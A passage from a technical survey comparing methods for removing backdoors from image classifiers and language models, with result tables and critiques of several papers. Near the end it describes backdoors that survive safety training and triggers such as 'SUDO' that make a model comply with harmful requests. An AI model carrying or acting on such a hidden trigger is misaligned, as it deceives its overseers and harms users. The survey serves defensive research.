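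As a rough calculation, suppose L_pro is 40 times the error rate on clean pictures plus 5 times the ASR, and w_pro is 1. The VGG13 network with BadNets starts with an accuracy of 86.07% and an ASR of 97.25%, which gives an initial L_pro of about 10.4. Removing the backdoor completely would lower the first term by 0.47. Losing one percentage point of accuracy would add 0.04 to the first term and 0.20 to the second. On these two terms alone, complete removal would offset a loss of about two points of accuracy, or about five points if w_acc were 5 instead of 20. The activation term can justify a larger loss in either case.

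CARE has a simpler objective, (1 − α) × ASR + α × (1 − accuracy). At α = 0.2, its usual setting for backdoors, one point of ASR counts as much as four points of accuracy. In CARE's tests on three backdoored networks, repair reduced accuracy by less than 1% at every α from 0.1 to 0.9. For one of the networks, which classifies pictures of clothing, a higher α left more of the backdoor in place.

Sun and colleagues varied SHARPEN's weights one at a time on VGG13 with BadNets, and the default values were always the best or close to it. They did not repeat this test on VGG16, where repair had much greater drawbacks.

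### Results by network and attack

Sun and colleagues report relative changes. For VGG13 with BadNets, an ASR change of −99.12 means the ASR fell by 99.12% of its starting value. It could not have fallen by 99.12 percentage points, because it started at 97.25%. The last two columns of the table convert these changes into percentages before and after repair.

| Network and data | Attack | Relative ASR change (%) | Relative accuracy change (%) | ASR before and after (%) | Accuracy before and after (%) |
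|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | BadNets | −99.12 | −0.60 | 97.25 → 0.86 | 86.07 → 85.55 |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | Blend | −98.08 | −0.78 | 98.84 → 1.90 | 86.22 → 85.55 |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | WaNet | −98.97 | −1.48 | 94.47 → 0.97 | 85.64 → 84.37 |
| ResNet18, GTSRB | BadNets | −99.94 | +7.02 | 99.38 → 0.06 | 86.89 → 92.99 |
| ResNet18, GTSRB | Blend | −99.99 | +0.48 | 99.88 → 0.01 | 86.08 → 86.49 |
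| ResNet18, GTSRB | WaNet | −99.98 | +6.51 | 92.82 → 0.02 | 87.93 → 93.65 |
| VGG16, ten ImageNet classes | BadNets | −99.84 | −11.30 | 94.64 → 0.15 | 90.67 → 80.42 |
| VGG16, ten ImageNet classes | Blend | −86.94 | −2.62 | 99.82 → 13.04 | 88.17 → 85.86 |
| VGG16, ten ImageNet classes | WaNet | −88.94 | −1.98 | 84.28 → 9.32 | 87.46 → 85.73 |

The VGG13 results are very good, even against WaNet. The accuracy gains on ResNet18 are less impressive than they look. In Sun and colleagues' separate experiment on adversarial examples, a ResNet18 trained on the same traffic signs had an accuracy of 98.98%, so the backdoored versions began about 11 to 13 points below what this kind of network can achieve, and repair recovered only part of the difference.

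VGG16 was harder to repair. Against BadNets, SHARPEN removed the backdoor but lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. Sun and colleagues demonstrate the layer ranking on this case. Against Blend, SHARPEN left an ASR of 13.04%, above the 10% limit that Song and colleagues use. APRNN, a rival method based on linear programming, left an ASR of about 11% against BadNets on VGG16 but kept accuracy at 90.6%, so a defender might prefer it.

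Sun and colleagues rank methods by the relative accuracy change minus the relative ASR change. A 1% loss of accuracy therefore lowers the score as much as a 1% smaller cut in the ASR, so the VGG16 repair still scores 88.54 despite its substantial loss of accuracy. SHARPEN had the best average score on each network, but not the best score against every attack.

SHARPEN's headline lead of 10.56 on backdoors comes from ResNet18 alone, where INNER was the runner-up. One of INNER's figures there must be an error, since a 19.86% increase from an accuracy of 86.89% would give more than 100%. The error raises INNER's average and makes SHARPEN's lead look smaller.

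SHARPEN was also fast on the other two networks, taking about 32 seconds on VGG13 and 28 on ResNet18. CARE took much longer on VGG16, mostly because it locates neurons by intervening on them one at a time. Locating neurons took CARE 34,324 seconds, compared with 12 for SHARPEN. The next fastest method on VGG16 was INNER, which took 618 seconds overall, compared with 181 for SHARPEN. None of these times includes training a clean network for comparison.

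### Testing the choice of neurons

On VGG13 with BadNets, the overall score peaked when K, the number of neurons selected, was 20. Sun and colleagues suggest that a smaller K leaves out neurons the repair needs, while a larger one adds unnecessary changes and makes the search harder. K hardly affected the running time, because most of that time was spent running pictures through the network to score the candidates.

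They then used the same search on other neurons in this network. The table gives relative changes.

| Neurons repaired | ASR change (%) | Accuracy change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | −99.12 | −0.60 |
| Random | −0.51 | −1.53 |
| Lowest-ranked | −0.05 | −0.14 |

With random or lowest-ranked neurons, the ASR stayed at about 97%. This is strong evidence that the neuron ranking finds weights that can switch off the backdoor, at least for one attack on one network. The result does not test the layer ranking. SHARPEN ranks neurons only within the suspect layers, so the lowest-ranked neurons come from the same layers as the highest-ranked. Sun and colleagues do not say whether the random neurons came from those layers or from the whole network. Testing the layer ranking would require applying the same neuron selection to low-scoring layers, and they report no such comparison.

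CARE's results suggest that ranking the layers may add little when the trigger is a simple patch. The CARE team chose in advance to repair only fully connected layers, reasoning that convolutional layers tend to extract local features. On a traffic-sign network, this lowered the ASR from 98.08% to zero and accuracy only from 96.57% to 96.54%. However, the team measured the ASR with a trigger they had reconstructed from the network, and the attacker's real trigger may have remained more effective.

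The same experiments show that a search needs some way to choose which weights to change. Across three backdoored networks, repairing the neurons that CARE selected lowered the ASR by an average of 99.5%. Searching over all the weights for the same length of time lowered it by 36.2%, and searching over randomly chosen neurons lowered it by 6.4%.

### Replacing the clean network

In these tests, a defender who had the clean network would have done better to use it than to repair the backdoored one. Sun and colleagues trained each network for 100 passes through the data, then for ten more with triggered pictures added. The extra training taught the network little of value, so repair could preserve almost nothing useful that the clean network lacked.

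Repair makes more sense if the network has learned something useful since it was clean. Suppose a company adapts a trusted public network to recognise its own products, using data that turns out to be poisoned. The public version is clean but cannot recognise the products. Comparing the two networks could help locate the backdoor, although neurons that changed to recognise the products would also score highly.

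SHARPEN uses the clean network only to rank the layers. The search for new weights needs just the backdoored network and some clean and triggered pictures, so a substitute for the clean network would only have to produce a useful ranking. But the substitute would have to be closely related to the backdoored network, because SHARPEN compares the two neuron by neuron, and neurons in the same position may have unrelated functions in networks trained separately. Sun and colleagues report no test of a substitute.

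One candidate is an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training. *NeuRecover* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022) used checkpoints to repair ordinary errors. It looked for weights that had changed greatly and that affected pictures the network used to classify correctly but now got wrong, leaving out weights that affected pictures the network had since learned to classify. For a backdoor, the pictures now classified wrongly would be those with the trigger, and leaving out weights that affect newly learned pictures would help protect the company's product recognition. But someone who downloads a finished network rarely has its checkpoints, and if the training data was poisoned from the start, early checkpoints may contain the backdoor too.

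A defender could instead fine-tune a copy of the backdoored network on clean data. Neural attention distillation, which *Selective Amnesia* (2022) describes, uses this kind of copy as a "teacher" for the original network. But the copy may keep the backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports that plain fine-tuning left networks in a region where the backdoor still worked, even with all the available clean data. *PBP* (2024) reports that malware classifiers often returned to their backdoored behaviour during fine-tuning. If both networks respond to the trigger in the same way, their attributions will differ little at the neurons the defender needs to find.

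*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) makes the backdoored network unlearn clean data and identifies suspect neurons by how they change, much as TSBD does. Backdoor neurons became more active during unlearning, so a defender could look for them without a clean network.

The defender might also not need a second network. If Deep SHAP used the same picture without its trigger as the background, the attributions would divide up only the trigger's effect, as in the layer edit by Yang and colleagues. SHARPEN already requires triggered pictures, so the defender would only need their clean originals as well.

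## Fine-tuning one layer or the whole network

The rank-one edit and SHARPEN both need at least one example of the trigger. Fine-tuning usually needs only clean data, so many more defenders can use it. They can retrain one layer or the whole network. But plain fine-tuning, which continues training with the ordinary loss, often leaves the backdoor working even when every weight is free to change. The defender therefore has to choose a training loss as well as which layers to train.

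### Why plain fine-tuning often fails

A backdoored network already classifies clean pictures well, so fine-tuning on them changes it little. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the gradient with respect to the true class's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. The gradient is −0.5 when p is 0.5 and −0.01, 50 times smaller, when p is 0.99. Neurons that are inactive on clean pictures, like those Fine-Pruning removes, receive no gradient.

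Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with a Blend backdoor for 100 passes on a clean 5% of the training data. The attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. In the last convolutional layer, the gradients were small and most neurons' weights hardly changed in size. The neurons most involved in the backdoor did not receive larger gradients than the others.

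In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, the researchers looked into why fine-tuning can fail even with all the available clean data. They measured the performance of four backdoored networks along the straight line from the original weights θ₀ to the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

θ(t) = θ₀ + t(θ₁ − θ₀)

For WaNet, SSBA and the input-aware attack, the clean loss fell steadily between t = 0 and t = 1, but the networks still responded to the trigger. When the researchers continued along the same line, from t = 1 towards t = 2, the attack success rate dropped sharply with little harm to clean performance, so fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough.

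The outcome also depends on how much of the training data the attacker poisoned. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found that plain fine-tuning worked against BadNets, Blend and SSBA when at least 10% of the training images were poisoned, but generally failed at 5% or less. The 10% figure is not a general threshold, since plain fine-tuning in the D3 tests left an ASR of 96.11% against Blend at that rate. The two teams' different training settings probably explain the discrepancy.

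### Retraining only the classifier

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the last layer, which scores the classes, has only 512 × 10 = 5,120 of the network's roughly 11 million weights. Retraining only this layer takes little compute, and makes sense if the backdoor depends on how it combines the features from earlier layers, which can then stay unchanged.

Xu, Gu and Sakurai's *PAD-FT* (2024) builds a repair on this idea. The defender has the poisoned training set but no separate clean data, so the method first selects images that are probably clean. It computes a loss for every training image and keeps the 250 with the lowest loss in each CIFAR-10 class, 2,500 in all. The loss is the average of ordinary cross-entropy and a reversed version that swaps the prediction and the label.

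This selection is risky because a backdoored network also fits its poisoned pictures well. With 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, about half the pictures labelled with the target class contain the trigger. Xu and colleagues do not report how many poisoned pictures their method selected. They found that selecting too many pictures made the repair worse, which they attribute to poisoned pictures entering the set.

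The second step limits the activations in every layer. If aₗ is the list of activations at layer l and zₗ is a list of upper bounds, the layer now outputs

āₗ = min(aₗ, zₗ)

The method sets the bounds as low as possible while keeping the network's outputs on the selected pictures close to the original ones. Suppose a neuron's output ranges from 0 to 2 on clean pictures but reaches 9 when the trigger is present. A bound of 2 leaves the neuron's behaviour on clean pictures unchanged and removes most of the trigger's signal.

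The defender retrains the classifier layer only after this step. Half of the training loss rewards correct labels, and the other half rewards giving the same prediction when a picture has been flipped or its brightness or contrast has changed. The table shows clean accuracy followed by ASR, both in per cent, with 10% of the training data poisoned.

| Data | Attack | No repair | Clipping only | Clipping and retraining |
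|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 91.8 / 93.8 | 83.3 / 28.1 | 85.3 / 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend | 93.7 / 99.8 | 83.0 / 28.5 | 83.4 / 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 90.6 / 96.9 | 84.8 / 20.2 | 86.9 / 8.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | 67.2 / 86.0 | 62.0 / 0.2 | 57.0 / 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Blend | 69.4 / 99.4 | 62.9 / 0.4 | 50.6 / 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | WaNet | 71.1 / 100.0 | 62.4 / 0.7 | 54.9 / 0.5 |

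Clipping accounted for most of the drop in attack success rate (ASR). On CIFAR-100, clipping alone brought the ASR below 1%, and retraining the classifier then lowered accuracy by another 5 to 12 points. The method selected only 25 pictures per class for that dataset, which may be too few. Even on CIFAR-10, the full repair lowered accuracy by about 4 to 10 points.

These results are therefore weak evidence that a defender can leave the earlier layers unchanged. The method keeps those layers' weights but caps their activations, which changes what the layers compute. Xu and colleagues also tested only two poisoning rates, 5% and 10%.

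Min and colleagues tested classifier retraining without clipping. At high poisoning rates, it worked better than fine-tuning the whole network: it brought the ASR below 5% for all four attacks and lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. It failed completely at low rates. The next table gives averages over four attacks on CIFAR-10, with 1% or 0.5% of the training data poisoned.

| Weights trained | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
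|---|---|---|
| None | 94.68 | 90 |
| Classifier only | 94.35 | 91 |
| Whole network | 92.61 | 74 |
| Whole network, after resetting the classifier to random weights | 93.64 | 53 |
| Everything except the classifier, which stays at random weights | 91.81 | 15 |

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues plotted the features that reach the classifier under the Blend attack. Triggered pictures formed their own cluster at 10% poisoning but were mixed in with real members of the target class at 1%. If a triggered picture of a frog and a real picture of an airplane have nearly the same features, retraining the classifier alone can't separate them, so the earlier layers have to produce different features.

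### Pushing the classifier so that the features move

The last row of the table comes close to a solution but costs almost three points of accuracy, because the earlier layers must adapt to a classifier with random weights. Min and colleagues' main method, feature shift tuning (FST), trains the classifier as well but penalises it for resembling the original. It starts from random classifier weights w and minimises

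L(θ, w) + α⟨w, w₀⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖

L is the ordinary loss on clean pictures, θ is the weights of the earlier layers, and w₀ is the backdoored classifier. The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ multiplies matching weights and adds the results. The length of w is fixed, so only a change in its direction can lower the penalty. For example, if w₀ is (3, 4), the penalty is 25α when w returns to w₀, zero when w is the perpendicular (−4, 3), and −25α when w is the opposite (−3, −4).

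Once the classifier weights the features differently, the earlier layers must change to keep clean pictures correctly labelled, but the training does not require them to keep triggered pictures near the target class. The penalty does not guarantee removal, because the earlier layers could in principle rotate all their features together and preserve the backdoor. In practice, FST separated triggered pictures from real members of the target class.

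VGG19-BN was an exception. It ends in several fully connected layers, and penalising only the last one failed to remove the backdoor. The layer before it may have adjusted to offset the penalty, leaving the earlier features unchanged. Extending the penalty to all the fully connected layers brought the average ASR below 5%.

FST needs little data or training. With 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set (1,000 images) and ten passes of training, it cut the average ASR from 87.81% to 0.52%. Even with 50 clean images, it brought the overall ASR below 2%. It also cut the ASR of Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to keep triggered and clean features close together, from 83.03% to 1.37%.

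Clean accuracy fell more in a large pre-trained network. On Tiny ImageNet, FST reduced the ASR of a Swin transformer from 95.41% to 0.19%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.22% to 79.67%. Min and colleagues acknowledge that moving the features can damage what such a network learned in pre-training.

### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

Zhu and colleagues leave the classifier's direction free and increase the gradients instead. Their method, FT-SAM, looks for weights that still work on clean pictures after the worst small disturbance:

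min_w max_ε L(w + ε), with ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ

T is a diagonal table of the weights' absolute values, so large weights can be disturbed more. Zhu and colleagues chose this rule because neurons involved in the backdoor often had large weights. If g is the gradient of the clean loss, the approximate worst disturbance is

ε = ρT²g / ‖Tg‖

For weights of 4 and 1 with equal gradients of 1 and ρ = 1, the disturbances are about 3.88 and 0.24, so the larger weight moves 16 times as far. The method then computes the gradient at the disturbed weights and uses it to update the original ones. Adversarial Neuron Pruning also searches for a harmful disturbance, but uses it to decide which neurons to remove.

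In the network where plain fine-tuning had left an ASR of 82.22%, FT-SAM left 4.91%, with a clean accuracy of 92.44%. The gradients were now larger at neurons more involved in the backdoor. FT-SAM did less well in the later D3 tests on German traffic signs, where it left an ASR of 68.74% against Blend and 40.12% against SSBA. Part of the difference may come from the trigger, since Zhu and colleagues mixed in the Blend pattern at half the strength the D3 team used.

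### Distance-driven repair

D3 follows directly from the experiment along the straight line. If the backdoor weakens as the weights move further from their starting point, the defender can reward distance itself. The ideal version maximises the distance from the original weights while keeping the clean loss below a limit ε. In practice, D3 minimises

−‖θₛ − θ₀,ₛ‖ + λ max(0, L(θ) − ε)

where θₛ is a chosen subset of the weights, normally the fully connected layers, and θ₀,ₛ holds their original values. The defaults are ε = 0.1 and λ = 10. While the clean loss is below 0.1, the second term is zero and training only increases the distance. Above that limit, the penalty pulls the network back towards accurate predictions. D3 also keeps the length of θₛ constant, because otherwise it could gain distance just by scaling up the weights without changing any prediction.

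All the network's weights can change, but the distance term applies only to θₛ. Rewarding distance in every layer would risk overfitting the small clean set.

D3 and FST are close relatives. If w and w₀ both have length C, then

‖w − w₀‖² = 2C² − 2⟨w, w₀⟩

so increasing the distance is the same as decreasing FST's inner product. The main differences are that D3 tolerates a small clean loss before it penalises the network, and that FST begins by resetting the classifier.

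The theory behind D3 is only a rough guide. Near a minimum of the backdoor's loss, moving the weights by t times a step d raises that loss by approximately (t²/2)dᵀHd, where H describes the curvature, so doubling the distance roughly quadruples the rise. But dᵀHd can be zero in a flat direction, and the weights could move far in that direction without removing the backdoor.

An attacker can exploit this by training the backdoored network so that the surrounding region is flat. With the strongest version of this attack on Blend, the ASR was 91.93% after FT-SAM, 12.64% after FST and 2.74% after D3. In the same test, D3 reduced clean accuracy from 91.76% to 91.49%.

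Across seven ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, D3 lowered the average attack success rate from 96.91% to 0.46%, using 2,500 clean images. As with TSBD, average clean accuracy rose only because some networks started out less accurate than the rest. There were three such networks here, and accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.2 points on the other four. In one case on CIFAR-100, Song and colleagues found that accuracy on one class fell by at least 24 points after D3, although overall accuracy rose.

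The balance between the two goals depends on λ. Increasing it from 10 to 40 raised accuracy against Blend from 92.29% to 92.78% but also raised the ASR from 0.22% to 23.36%. A defender who cannot measure the ASR would see only the improvement in accuracy.

### Using weight symmetry

*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that changes weights across the whole network without singling out a layer. The method relies on the fact that a defender can reorder the neurons within a layer and rearrange the next layer's weights to match, which changes the network's weights but not the function it computes.

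A network with two hidden neurons might have input weights (1, −1) and output weights (2, −1). Swapping the neurons changes these to (−1, 1) and (−1, 2) without changing the network's behaviour. Averaging the two versions gives input weights of (0, 0), so neither neuron receives any input. The averaged network has lost both the backdoor and its normal behaviour, and clean training can then rebuild the normal behaviour.

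The method, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), uses a curve instead of a straight line. It makes a copy θ_B of the backdoored network θ_A and reorders the copy's neurons so that their activations differ as much as possible from the original's. It then joins the two networks with

γ(t) = (1 − t)²θ_A + 2t(1 − t)θ_C + t²θ_B

and trains the middle point θ_C on clean data so that networks all along the curve have a low clean loss. The defender takes the network at t = 0.4. Its response to the trigger is weaker, but its clean accuracy has suffered too.

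To recover accuracy, the second stage reorders this network to match the original as closely as possible, trains another curve between them, and again takes the point at t = 0.4. One round is not enough to remove the backdoor, so Peng and colleagues run both stages three times, with light fine-tuning between rounds. Each curve takes 200 passes through the clean data, so the six curves take 1,200, compared with ten for FST.

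The paper's mathematical argument shows that reordering raises an upper bound on the loss for triggered pictures. This does not prove that the loss itself rises, and the same step raises the bound for clean pictures too. The experiments are better evidence. On CIFAR-10, the newer SAPA attack had an ASR of 7.41% after TSC, compared with 79.80% after FT-SAM. On ImageNet100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, TSC kept the ASR below 13% in every test but usually lowered accuracy by about 4 to 9 points.

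The table compares each team's main CIFAR-10 results. The teams used different attacks and poisoning rates, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Clean data | Test cases | Clean accuracy before and after (%) | ASR before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-SAM | 5% | 10 | 91.24 → 92.10 | 95.71 → 2.47 |
| FST | 2% | 19 | 94.06 → 93.07 | 87.81 → 0.52 |
| D3 | 5% | 7 | 91.04 → 91.93 | 96.91 → 0.46 |
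| TSC | 5% | 16 | 93.2 → 90.5 | 88.5 → 5.5 |

TSC's advantage is that it can reuse whatever training method produced the network, including methods that need no labels. Peng and colleagues used TSC to repair image encoders, which turn pictures into features for classifiers to use.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

Evidence from language models suggests that changing many weights is not enough to remove a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in language models and then applied standard safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards answers that people prefer) and adversarial training on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely,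 which made the backdoor harder to notice.

Supervised fine-tuning probably fails here because, as in image classifiers, ordinary examples do not activate the backdoor. The adversarial result shows a different problem. If the training inputs resemble the trigger without containing it, the model can lower its loss by keeping the backdoor and responding to a narrower trigger.

None of these procedures rewards distance from the original weights, so the result is not direct evidence against FST or D3. Later work is more encouraging, though it covers easier cases. In a small test on text classifiers, *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* reports that D3 cut the ASR from 88.93% to 1.35% on film reviews and from 96.68% to 1.23% on news articles, while accuracy fell by at most one point. Researchers have also tried narrower repairs on models that write text, such as fine-tuning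 selected attention heads. In one such model, Antoun and colleagues largely blocked a language-switching trigger by removing a few internal features.

### Whether untouched layers keep a usable backdoor

The main disagreement is about the layers that a partial repair leaves unchanged. They may still detect the trigger, but this is harmless if a repaired layer stops the signal from reaching the output. The successful rank-one edits show that a repair can do this. However, the signal could still reach the output by another route, or later training could reconnect it and reactivate the backdoor.

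Image encoders provide the clearest example of this danger. Peng and colleagues took encoders that an attacker had backdoored and trained new classifiers on their features. With the CIFAR-10 encoders, the ASR was still above 98% on all three datasets they tried. Repairing the encoders with TSC lowered it to between 1.68% and 10.26%. Gu and colleagues had earlier seen a weaker version of this effect when they retrained the last three layers of their traffic-sign network. However, the encoder attack was designed to survive a new classifier, so less of the backdoor may remain after ordinary poisoning.

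Existing comparisons do not show how much of the network a defender must change. Min and colleagues got a better result from training everything except the classifier than from training only the classifier, but the first method changed thousands of times as many weights and also reset the classifier before training. Either difference could explain the better result.

The closest experiment to a test of single-layer repair is in the supplement to D3. D3 applied its distance term to ten layers of a PreAct-ResNet18, one at a time, against six attacks, and suppressed the backdoor whichever layer it used. Accuracy was best preserved with the last three layers and worst with the middle layers. This suggests that the choice of layer matters more for accuracy than for removing the backdoor. But the rest of the network was free to change in every run, so the experiment does not test whether repairing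 one layer is enough.

A decisive test would fine-tune the suspect layer, a random layer with a similar number of weights, and the whole network in separate runs, using the same objective and clean data. In the first two runs, all other weights would have to stay fixed, as would the running averages in the normalisation layers, which can change during training even when the weights do not. Each run would need its own learning rate, because a single rate could put one at a disadvantage. Min and colleagues used rates of 0.3 to 0.7 for the classifier alone but 0.01 to 0.03 for the whole network.

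The experimenters would then compare attack success rates at equal clean accuracy, over poisoning rates from 0.5% to 10%. If fine-tuning the suspect layer worked as well as fine-tuning all layers, and clearly better than fine-tuning a random one, that would support locating the backdoor before repairing it. If fine-tuning the random layer worked equally well, the fine-tuning objective would matter more than the location. If only fine-tuning all layers worked, the layers left unchanged in the single-layer repairs would still carry a usable part of the backdoor.

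## Purifying selected layers and attention heads in language models

Language models usually have dozens of layers, each with many attention heads, so a defender can repair several neighbouring layers or a few heads instead of repairing just one layer or changing every weight.

Early layers mostly handle words and grammar, which all later processing depends on, so changing them can damage everything the model writes. *Plato's Form* cites earlier studies that found most language-model backdoors in the middle layers, where models form meanings and link them to tasks, so a defender may be able to repair a model without changing its early layers.

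Attention heads are candidates for repair because only they move information between positions in the text. The trigger sits at one position and the model writes its answer at another, so some heads must carry the trigger's signal. In Llama-2-7B, each of the 1,024 heads has about 2.1 million of the model's 6.7 billion weights, so repairing 32 heads would change only about 1% of the weights.

Both plans can fail if the backdoor is somewhere else. Jin, Li and colleagues note in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* that the Re-init repair, which resets only the higher layers, does not work against an attack that poisons the lower ones.

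### Building a prototype from simulated backdoors

ProtoPurify, which *Plato's Form* introduced in February 2026, repairs a band of layers without requiring the defender to know the trigger or the attacker's chosen output. The defender needs the clean base model that the suspect model was fine-tuned from, which is often realistic because many companies adapt public models such as Llama 3. As with SHARPEN, the repair is worth doing only if the suspect model has learned something useful that the base model lacks.

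The method relies on different backdoors changing the weights of the same base model in partly similar directions. A defender can therefore plant some backdoors, measure the direction they share and look for it in the suspect model.

For each simulated attack, the defender fine-tunes two copies of the base model with the same settings. One copy trains on clean data, and the other trains on the same data with triggered examples added. If θ_c and θ_b are the weights of the two copies, the backdoor vector is

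v = θ_b − θ_c

The subtraction removes most of what both copies learned about the task. Suppose the base model has two weights, both zero. Clean training moves them to (1.0, 0.2), and training with triggers moves them to (1.1, 0.9). Subtracting the first pair from the second gives the backdoor vector (0.1, 0.7), in which the task's large change to the first weight has almost disappeared.

The defender repeats this with different triggers and attacks, then averages the vectors from each dataset into a prototype. Averaging keeps the changes that recur across attacks and tends to cancel chance differences. The researchers chose 50 vectors for each prototype. To choose a prototype for a suspect model, the defender subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's to get w, then picks the prototype with the highest cosine similarity to w.

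### Setting the boundary and suppressing the backdoor

ProtoPurify scores each layer l by comparing the suspect's weight changes there, w_l, with the matching part of the prototype, p_l:

s_l = |cos(w_l, p_l)|

The boundary is the layer where this score jumps, defined as the first that meets both of these conditions:

s_l ≥ μ + κσ

s_l − s_(l−1) ≥ εσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the lowest layers, while κ and ε set how large the score and the jump must be. Suppose μ is 0.10, σ is 0.01, κ is 3 and ε is 2. A layer then needs a score of at least 0.13 and a jump of at least 0.02 from the layer below. If layers 5, 6 and 7 score 0.12, 0.17 and 0.18, the boundary is layer 6. ProtoPurify leaves layers 1 to 5 unchanged and repairs the others.

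Each of those layers contains several tables of weights. For each table, let ΔW be the suspect's weights minus the base model's. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits this change into simple parts:

ΔW = Σᵢ λᵢaᵢbᵢᵀ

Each part is a rank-one matrix, like the change in the one-layer edit, and λᵢ is its strength. If ΔP is the prototype's version of the same table, the part's backdoor signal is

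cᵢ = |⟨ΔP, aᵢbᵢᵀ⟩|

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If a part's signal is at least η standard deviations above the average for its table, ProtoPurify reduces its strength to (1 − α)λᵢ. If α is 0.9, a strength of 5 becomes 0.5. The repair changes only ΔW, so for any α up to 1 it just undoes some of the fine-tuning.

### How well ProtoPurify works

The main tests used five text-classification datasets and four attacks. BadNets inserts a trigger word, and BadEdit plants a similar trigger by editing weights directly. A CBA backdoor activates only when several triggers appear together, and a VPI backdoor activates on a topic instead of a fixed word. The table gives percentages before and after repair, averaged over the five datasets.

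| Attack | Llama3-8B: ASR | Llama3-8B: clean accuracy | Mistral-7B: ASR | Mistral-7B: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0 → 8.4 | 87.7 → 85.0 | 86.7 → 12.0 | 85.4 → 83.9 |
| BadEdit | 89.1 → 9.2 | 65.0 → 70.3 | 96.4 → 9.4 | 70.8 → 66.4 |
| CBA | 99.9 → 9.7 | 92.6 → 89.3 | 93.6 → 14.0 | 91.4 → 88.8 |
| VPI | 99.8 → 13.0 | 84.2 → 79.0 | 98.6 → 21.8 | 83.0 → 81.7 |

These results are good for a method that does not know the trigger, but they fall short of the headline claim in *Plato's Form* of an attack success rate (ASR) below 10% with less than a 3% drop in clean performance. The ASR stayed above 10% in 24 of the 40 cases and reached 33.1% in the worst. Clean accuracy fell by more than three points in 17 cases, including one where it fell by 9.6 points.

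ProtoPurify generally balanced removing the backdoor and preserving accuracy better than the six other methods tested, though some of the comparisons are too easy. Against CBA on film reviews, fine-tuning cut the ASR of Llama3-8B to 9.9% but left accuracy at only 58.1%, while ProtoPurify achieved 4.4% and 91.3%. In *Backdoor Collapse*, clean fine-tuning kept the same model's accuracy on the same dataset at 94.6% or higher, although it removed little of the backdoor. The fine-tuning baseline for ProtoPurify therefore seems to have reduced accuracy by an unusual amount.

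The classification tests also favour ProtoPurify because the defender simulated the same four kinds of attack used in the tests, although never on the dataset under test. In a harder test, the defender applied prototypes from classification to conversational models. Two of the three attacks in that test, DTBA and AutoPoison, had not been simulated. The ASR still fell to between 6.0% and 9.0% in all six cases, and clean performance fell by at most 4.4 points. These results are the best evidence that backdoors share a direction that a defender can learn in advance.

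Repair works less well when the collection of simulated attacks is small or badly matched. After repair, CBA's attack success rate on an emotion dataset was 37.2% with ten randomly chosen vectors and 6.7% with ten vectors from the right kinds of trigger.

Other experiments on Llama3-8B varied one part of the method at a time:

- **Removing the task:** When the researchers left out the clean copy and subtracted only the base model, BadNets on film reviews kept an ASR of 73.5%, compared with 9.3% for the full method. On the emotion dataset, clean accuracy collapsed.
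- **Averaging:** Replacing the average with the direction in which the vectors vary most raised the mean ASR from about 10% to 17%. That direction reflects how the backdoors differ, while the defender wants what they share.
- **Strength:** An α between 0.9 and 1 worked best. Above 1, the method reverses the suspicious parts instead of shrinking them, and clean accuracy quickly fell to zero.
- **Boundary:** Starting the repair at a deeper layer preserved more accuracy but left more of the backdoor. The rule chose layer 4 for the emotion dataset and layer 6 for film reviews.

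Llama3-8B has 32 layers, so these boundaries protect only the first few. ProtoPurify therefore repairs nearly the whole network, and most of its selectivity must come from choosing which parts of each weight matrix to weaken. On models with no backdoor, it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on emotion classification and 2.6 points on film reviews.

The researchers also tested an attacker who knows the method and strengthens the backdoor's parts in advance. Strengthening them by 20% did not help the attacker, since the average ASR after repair was still between 7.8% and 11.1%. Strengthening them by 50% cut clean accuracy to 48.3%. They report no test of an attack on the lowest layers. Such an attack looks more dangerous because it could raise the scores that set μ and would put the backdoor in layers that ProtoPurify never changes.

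### Finding the heads that carry the signal

In ProtoPurify's measurements of models with the CBA backdoor, the average backdoor signal was 0.107 higher than in clean models in the MLP blocks, but only 0.004 higher in the attention blocks. This seems to be evidence against repairing attention heads, but a repair could also work in places where training changes the weights less. For example, an MLP could store the attacker's response while attention heads carry the trigger's signal to it.

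In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for such heads in Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They planted three kinds of backdoor. One makes the model label sports news as world news. Another makes it give the same refusal to every request that begins "Current year: 2024". The third makes it comply with harmful requests that contain the word "SUDO".

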